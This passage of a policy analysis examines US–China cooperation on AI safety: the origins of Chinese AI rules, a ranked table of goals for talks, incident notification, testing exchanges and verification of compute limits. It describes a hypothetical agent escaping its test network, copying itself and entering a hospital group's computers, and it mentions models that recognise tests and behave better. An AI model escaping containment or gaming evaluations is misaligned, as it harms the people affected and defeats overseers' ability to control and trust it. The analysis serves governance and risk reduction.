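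Some Chinese companies changed their practices in the autumn. The same newsletter covers a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. By December, in Thorbecke's view, Chinese AI companies were finding safety harder to ignore, though they had long had little reason to go beyond the law (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that observers at the Shanghai AI conference found that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance and that regulators cared most about controlling content.

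ByteDance and Z.ai both sent senior people to the Beijing dialogue, which may have influenced their approach to safety. But companies that already care about safety are more likely to accept such invitations. DeepSeek apparently did not attend, yet its engineers have been working on how to stop AI agents from cheating on their tasks.

### Rules the party wanted anyway

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment follows Chinese AI rules back through speeches, articles by scholars and disputes in the press. The rules on recommendation algorithms had domestic causes. They began with the party's alarm at news apps that chose what people read, and public anger over software that rushed delivery drivers later widened their scope.

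The deepfake rules drew more on foreign ideas. Chinese scholars followed the American debate about faked videos and wrote about it at home. Tencent, a large technology company, promoted the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which the regulator then used in its rules. Sheehan argues that foreign ideas enter Chinese policy when Chinese experts adapt them to something officials already want. In this case, officials wanted to control what people saw online.

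That goal explains nearly all of the binding rules. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI four days before the American and Chinese treasury teams met in New York in September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart. CAICT has found a similar difference in safety tests, Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #24*. Foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests more often check whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values.

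The Communist Party did not need foreign scientists to persuade it to control information. China's rules on algorithms and deepfakes also came too early to be a result of IDAIS, which had not yet met, and its model registry predates the first IDAIS statement. If anything, the scientists at Ditchley Park were asking Western governments for a version of the registry China already had.

### Where the language on loss of control came from

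The frontier risks in the frameworks are harder to explain by domestic politics, because a party worried about rumours and protests doesn't need to mention self-replicating AI. The dialogues are more likely to have influenced this part of the frameworks, and the first version appeared six months after the Beijing meeting.

However, Chinese officials had already raised the subject. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI, an American group, campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and so looked for encouraging quotations, but the date of the ambassador's statement is not in doubt.

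This leaves open whether foreign influence came a few years earlier. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned the same UN meeting that AI could cause human extinction, had signed two American open letters on AI risk that spring. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, some of whom had spent much of their careers abroad. Yao taught at American universities for decades before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, so it isn't obvious whether to call his views on AI foreign, Chinese or his own.

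The framework's warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power closely match two of the Beijing red lines, which is some evidence of borrowing. But researchers had been publishing the same ideas in English for years, in papers that a TC260 drafter could download. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Beijing meeting influenced the drafters, and would expect to see such wording 80 percent of the time if it did and 60 percent if they had only read the papers. Finding the wording would then raise the observer's estimate to about 57 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a modest rise, because the ideas were so easy to find elsewhere.

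China has also accepted the scientists' warnings much more readily than the measures they proposed. The frameworks describe loss of control at length, but they do not ban the systems that the scientists wanted banned, reserve a third of research budgets for safety or provide for verification by an international body.

The clearest evidence of a possible effect comes from Wei Kai's institute, but it is mixed. In July 2025 he signed a statement that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. But a later CAICT report ranked loss of control "medium-low priority" because, although it would be very severe, it was unlikely soon. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

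The new benchmark passes the timing check and is strong on access, since the man who signed the Shanghai statement directs the institute's AI work. Its content is also consistent with the statement. But the institute may have sent him to the meeting because it was already planning such tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the meeting, published its own frontier tests in the same month, so it had probably begun them before the scientists met. CAICT could have copied the laboratory's example, and it may have seen the laboratory as a competitor to keep up with.

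Events explain the changes of 2026 better than dialogue does. In the spring Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that Chinese officials were sceptical at first and treated the model as American hype or a pretext for restrictions. They then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Earlier in the year, Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings about OpenClaw, a popular piece of agent software. These two products probably influenced the appendix on agents in the latest framework more than any conference did.

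China also wants to be seen as a leader in governing AI. In July 2026 Xi attended the Shanghai AI conference for the first time and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and 29 countries signed up to found a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. A government with that ambition needs a respectable position on AI risk whether or not its officials worry about it. As with the test ban in the 1990s, a wish for standing abroad could produce texts that look sincere without any change of belief. It could also give sincere scientists an opening they lacked before.

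Arguments alone have done little to spread norms that require sacrifice. In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower frontier development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Trump also rejected it. After years of meetings, many people in China still trust the state to deal with a rogue system by unplugging it and shutting down the internet, a view described in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

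The evidence is good enough to say that domestic politics produced the binding rules, and that much of the language on frontier risk came from international research that Chinese scientists helped write. It can't show whether the dialogues led China to adopt that language sooner than reading the research alone would have. TC260 does not publish its drafting discussions. Xinhua's notice of the latest version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only two of the drafters, both research bodies of the internet regulator, and describes the rest as institutes and companies. The evidence is even thinner on what happens inside the laboratories. The scientists who sign the statements can't vouch for military projects or unreleased models they have never seen, just as the Soviet biologists couldn't vouch for Biopreparat.

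## Which goals are realistic for US–China AI safety talks

Most proposals for the US–China talks pursue one or more of six goals. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest, based on how much each government would have to give up and how easily it could catch the other cheating.

| Goal | Kind of norm | Closest historical case | What outsiders could see by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice of serious AI incidents | Mostly self-protective | US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Named contacts, a published definition, regular test messages |
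| Shared terms and testing methods | Self-protective | American speech describing coded locks, 1962 | A joint glossary, both sides' test results for the same public model |
| Securing models against criminals and terrorists | Self-protective for theft, reciprocal for published models | US–Chinese work on guarding nuclear material | Joint warnings about software flaws, common security standards |
| Human decision over nuclear and major military action | Self-protective for nuclear use, costly restraint for the rest | Coded locks for nuclear use, the germ-weapons ban for the rest | A joint text that defines "major", rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft |
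| Mutual disclosure of how the strongest models are tested | Reciprocal | Visits to civilian germ laboratories in the 1990s | Comparable test reports from developers in both countries |
| Checked limits on training or automated AI research | Costly restraint | ABM Treaty for large data centres, the germ-weapons ban for research | Joint research on inspection, but probably no limits |

### Which topics suit the talks

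*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for common ground by comparing the risks and governance approaches described in more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents, read in their original languages. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, such as concern about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. This suggests which subjects diplomats can raise without provoking a dispute. But the method measures only what governments and companies endorse in writing, and they most readily endorse positions that require the least of them.

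*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the risks a government takes by cooperating. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or let the rival plant a hidden flaw. The researchers compared these risks across four fields and judged research on verification and written protocols less risky than shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, or work on testing models.

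Cooperating on testing is risky because a good test must draw out the most a model can do. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. A rival that learned such a technique in a safety exchange could use it to improve its own products. Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on argument and examples and did not compare the benefits of cooperating in each field.

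The former officials in Kimmel's poll thought progress was more likely than not on nuclear risk and on using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, private groups, and nuclear risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes concentrating on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese institute that runs the military AI dialogue with Brookings, suggests a similar agenda of misuse by private groups, malfunctions and wider risks to society. American and Chinese experts therefore agree fairly well on where to begin, although most people who publish such proposals want talks.

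### An AI agent escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent that is good at finding software flaws. On a Friday night the agent breaks out of the test network and copies itself onto rented servers. By Saturday morning it has entered the computers of a Chinese hospital group. The company's engineers notice odd traffic at noon but don't know whether the agent has damaged anything. An escape from a Chinese laboratory into American hospitals would raise the same problems.

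The company has to call its own government first. Under one arrangement Elmgren and Koh describe, the US Commerce Department's testing centre would handle the technical side, because it already has testing agreements with the main American developers. The State Department, which runs the American end of the nuclear notification link, would pass the warning to China's foreign ministry and to engineers at the internet regulator. They would then alert the hospitals. If each of the four handovers took three hours, the hospitals would hear at midnight. Neither government has announced that it will use these offices.

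It is also unclear at noon on Saturday whether the escape meets the threshold for a notice. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Christopher LaRoche, a scholar cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

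*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how a poor threshold can miss incidents that need an international response. The paper develops eight criteria for identifying these incidents and applies them to ten cases. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no response. The paper also finds that European and Californian reporting rules mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer may detect the theft without being able to see what the thief does with the weights.

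Gomez and colleagues would therefore immediately escalate a few kinds of event, including the theft of model weights and a developer losing control of its model, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report any case of smallpox. Under this threshold, the company would call at noon. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but they would at least keep the channel in use. The criteria still exclude military systems where existing rules do, so an escaped military agent, which would probably frighten Beijing most, might not trigger a notice.

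The first message should contain facts that Chinese engineers can check against their own records, such as the time of the escape, the network addresses the agent has used and the systems it has reached. It should also cover what the agent can do and whether the company can stop it. The Americans could keep the model's weights and the details of the breakout secret.

A warning is more believable when it includes facts the other side can check. In the earlier hotline example, a notice lowered the estimated chance of a deliberate attack only from 20 to 12 percent, because an attacker would send a false notice half the time. But an attacker would be reluctant to hand over a list of the machines it had entered. If it did so in only one attack in ten, a notice with the list would lower the estimate to about 3 percent.

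Washington might still stay silent. Officials could hope the company would stop the agent before anyone in China noticed. Notifying Beijing would reveal that an unreleased model existed and could break into hospitals, and Beijing might publicise the failure. The company's lawyers might fear lawsuits. American intelligence agencies might already be inside the same network and not want Chinese engineers searching it. Beijing would have most of the same reasons to stay silent after a Chinese accident, and a Chinese company might also hide the accident from its own government.

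A government that stays silent about an incident risks being found out. Suppose that giving notice causes it one unit of embarrassment and that exposure after silence causes four. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. Victims and private security companies often trace intrusions, so exposure is probably more likely than after a nuclear accident at a remote base. The AI channel therefore has a better chance of being used than the 1971 agreement, under which neither side is publicly known to have sent an accident notice.

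The channel's most likely failure is that it works in tests but goes unused in a real incident, because the sender hopes to hide the incident or the recipient has cut contact over Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren propose adding a joint review after each incident, which the US–Soviet naval reviews suggest could change behaviour more than the notices themselves. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, also suggested advance notice of major training runs, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. That would give away much more, because it would reveal a developer's plans.

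### Shared terms and testing methods

Reporting incidents and exchanging testing methods need different arrangements. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as continuous and open to many parties, and incident reports as formal notices to a designated authority. A better testing method helps the country that uses it even if its rival tests nothing, so each government can benefit from exchanging methods without trusting the other.

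The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting here. It reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks produced results similar to his company's. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American researchers who had just visited China to discuss loss of control, concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured talks on it. At a Brookings event covered by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested several topics, including how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments they can't escape.

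The two governments could begin with models that anyone can download. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same test on the same published model and compare scores. If the scores differed, the institutes would learn that their methods differed, without revealing anything about a secret model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the British and American safety institutes have already tested models together, and that a wider network of institutes has run a pilot exercise.

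The exchange would still reveal some sensitive information. Questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks can contain dangerous details, and even harmless questions show what a government worries about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest focusing on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. This would be safer but would leave out the dangers that made both governments want talks.

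The exchange could easily produce a glossary that nobody uses. Asia Society lists eight Chinese state bodies with an interest in frontier AI, but none has clear authority to assess its risks. The American system is similarly divided. Delegates may agree on a method that no institution at home is responsible for adopting.

### Keeping models from thieves and terrorists

In May 2026 Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Elmgren and Koh report that he expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. The AI passages of the September agreement did not mention a protocol. Unofficial talks have made some progress. They produced a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from private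 groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

A developer that guards its model's weights protects itself whatever its rival does. The closest precedent is the American work on protecting Chinese nuclear material. But the American engineers usually had no interest in taking China's plutonium, whereas each government may suspect the other of wanting its AI models. Chow reports that even Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat who supports the talks, has mentioned exploiting China's vulnerabilities. A Chinese official would therefore hesitate to describe how a laboratory protects its weights.

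Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on general security standards while each developer keeps its own defences secret, as countries have done with encryption standards. The two governments could also fix flaws in open-source software that hospitals and banks in both countries use. Each fix would close a way in for criminals, but also for both countries' spies, who might prefer to leave some flaws unfixed.

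Security standards can't keep a model from terrorists if a company publishes its weights. The company would have to withhold them, and it would lose users to any competitor that kept publishing. Companies might accept this if they expected their rivals to do the same. But many leading Chinese models have published weights, so a rule against publishing dangerous models would probably burden China more than the US. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-source policy out of the talks, which would avoid a quarrel but still let terrorists download the models. The goal would therefore most likely fail because the two governments, though both condemn terrorism, would disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish.

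### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have already agreed in words to keep nuclear launches under human control, which requires little of either side. The next useful step would be a joint text that defines what counts as a "major" military action under the Shenzhen agreement. Agreeing on that definition would require each government to reveal something about how it plans to use AI in war.

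Even a clear rule could fail in practice. An officer who has to approve 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each and may accept whatever the system recommends. A foreign government could not observe this.

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would be easier to check, because nearby crews would notice a breach. Such rules might set a minimum distance between vessels or require signals showing what an uncrewed vessel is about to do. Ruhl notes that an American commission on AI recommended an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, and that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also praised that agreement as a model. But Beijing might refuse rules that made American patrols safer, for the same reason it distrusts crisis lines.

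### Showing each other how the strongest models perform

If the two governments exchange methods, neither can tell whether the other's developers use them unless those developers disclose which tests they ran on their strongest models and what they found. A state has more reason to allow this disclosure if it expects its rival to do the same, since test results can reveal what an unreleased model can do and roughly how far ahead its developer is.

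Developers in neither country are close to this yet. Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. American developers generally publish more, but they choose what to publish.

The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. American officials can download many of the best Chinese models and test them without asking, but the strongest American models are not available for download, so China would have to take more on trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want access to American models kept off the agenda, which would leave this imbalance in place.

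Technical tools might help a rival check a developer's claims. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on verifiable audits, which would let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate. Early experiments suggest that the parties can also run tests without revealing the test data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves a computing cluster, without both sides having to trust the same chips. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes, so an inspector could later check whether the operator's records were genuine.

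The proposed fingerprints provide raw evidence of what a declared cluster did, but they cannot find an undeclared one. The inspections of the 1990s had a similar gap at Russia's military laboratories. Disclosure of AI tests would probably fail in the same way. Companies would report in detail on models they were about to sell, but there would be no reports on military models or models that companies used only internally.

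### Limits on training and research

Some researchers want the two countries to cap the computing power used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four set numerical limits. Their thresholds for banning training range from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference.

The limit largely determines how hard it is to catch a violation. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would reach the lowest limit in about seven hours and the highest in nearly ten months. Satellite images could probably reveal a cluster that large by its buildings and power supply, but they could not show whether it was training a model or serving customers. One proposal would also regulate clusters of just 16 H100s, which could fit in an ordinary office.

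A cap would also become less useful as methods improved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that models well below the usual limits can still be dangerous, and that lowering the limits to catch them would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and commercial work. It also rates ways of monitoring and controlling chips, and most of those it finds best suited to a treaty are speculative or still need research. The ones ready for use have limited value for a treaty.

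*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers the harder problem of restricting research, which matters because better algorithms could undo a cap on computing power. It lists 28 possible ways to detect violations, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and spying. Some are not ready for use, and others may prove undesirable. Several would be very hard to apply across borders. For example, neither government seems likely to let the other's officials search its leading laboratories. Automated research is especially hard to detect because an AI system that improves training code may look much like one doing ordinary programming.

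Several weak detection methods could be enough in combination. In the game described earlier, a costly restraint can hold only if the rival catches more than a third of breaches. Three independent methods that each caught 15 percent would together catch about 39 percent. That passes the threshold, but each state would still have to be about 93 percent confident that the other would hold back. If each method caught 30 percent, the required confidence would fall to about 67 percent. Real methods would not be fully independent, because a government hiding a violation would try to defeat them all.

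The politics are also unfavourable. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September talks consider slowing frontier development, but both governments then rejected the idea. Kimmel warns that Beijing may regard such deals as a disguised attempt to contain China. At the Brookings event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. If the governments agreed on limits soon, the agreement would most likely collapse when one side suspected the other of hiding a data centre and could not prove it.

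Joint research on verification is more realistic. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping later arms control. A treaty limiting the size of such tests, signed by the two countries in 1974, came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to fool each other's monitoring equipment on a small test cluster. The research would reveal something about each side's hardware, and a participant could try to plant a hidden flaw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

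### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Supporters of modest talks disagree about where the talks should lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests sharing a little information about incidents and building on that. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), some analysts say modest steps could lead to deeper diplomatic ties. MacCarthy and Schonander would rather the talks stay a modest exchange of technical practices than become a negotiation.

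The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but warns that they could drift towards enforceable limits. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships in the 1920s, and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. It argues that if the United States restrained its own companies, other countries could catch up or overtake it. Soviet violations of the convention support part of this argument, since a ban without inspections gave the Soviet Union an advantage. But they are a stronger reason to avoid signing unverifiable limits than to avoid talks that might eventually make limits verifiable.

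People who want stronger measures have the opposite worry, that small agreements will replace larger ones. Kimmel acknowledges that either government might hold talks to look responsible, to add an item to a summit's results, or to delay binding rules. The incident channel could serve all three purposes even if nobody ever used it.

History doesn't support a general rule that small agreements lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, two months before a partial test ban, and agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents eight months before the missile treaties of 1972. But they were already negotiating the larger agreements when they made the smaller ones, so the smaller ones may have reflected an existing willingness to make deals rather than created it. China and the United States added several military agreements after their first maritime talks in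 1998, but none limited either side's forces. Their unofficial nuclear dialogue ran for 15 years without leading to official negotiations.

Small agreements are most likely to help when they produce something that a larger one would need. If an accident later made the governments willing to accept limits, they could use a definition of an AI incident, a tested way to compare models or a monitoring device that both sides have tried to defeat. Another statement that humans must stay in control would be less useful, because negotiators would still have to work out what it meant and how to check it.

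### False confidence

Talks can also make a government feel safer than it is, much as the Moscow meeting of 1986 wrongly reassured Lederberg about Sverdlovsk. An incident channel that carries no reports could mislead officials in the same way. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious Chinese AI accident happened during the year. If Beijing would report 80 percent of such accidents, a year without reports should lower the estimate to about 17 percent. If it would report only 10 percent, the estimate should barely change, falling to about 47 percent. Until some accidents have been reported through the channel, nobody can know which reporting rate is closer to the truth, and officials may prefer to assume the more reassuring 80 percent.

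Test results carry a similar risk. Two institutes may honestly report that a model passed, when it had detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. If both used a shared method, they would make the same mistake and each would take the other's result as confirmation. Each country would therefore be sensible to keep some of its tests secret, even from a cooperative rival.

The danger is probably smaller now than it would be between friendlier governments, because neither Washington nor Beijing seems inclined to trust the other too much. Legislators and company executives may be easier to reassure, since they don't see the intelligence and some would welcome a reason to avoid new rules. Officials could reduce the risk by publishing a list of what the channel leaves out, which may include military systems, and by continuing to test the rival's public models themselves.
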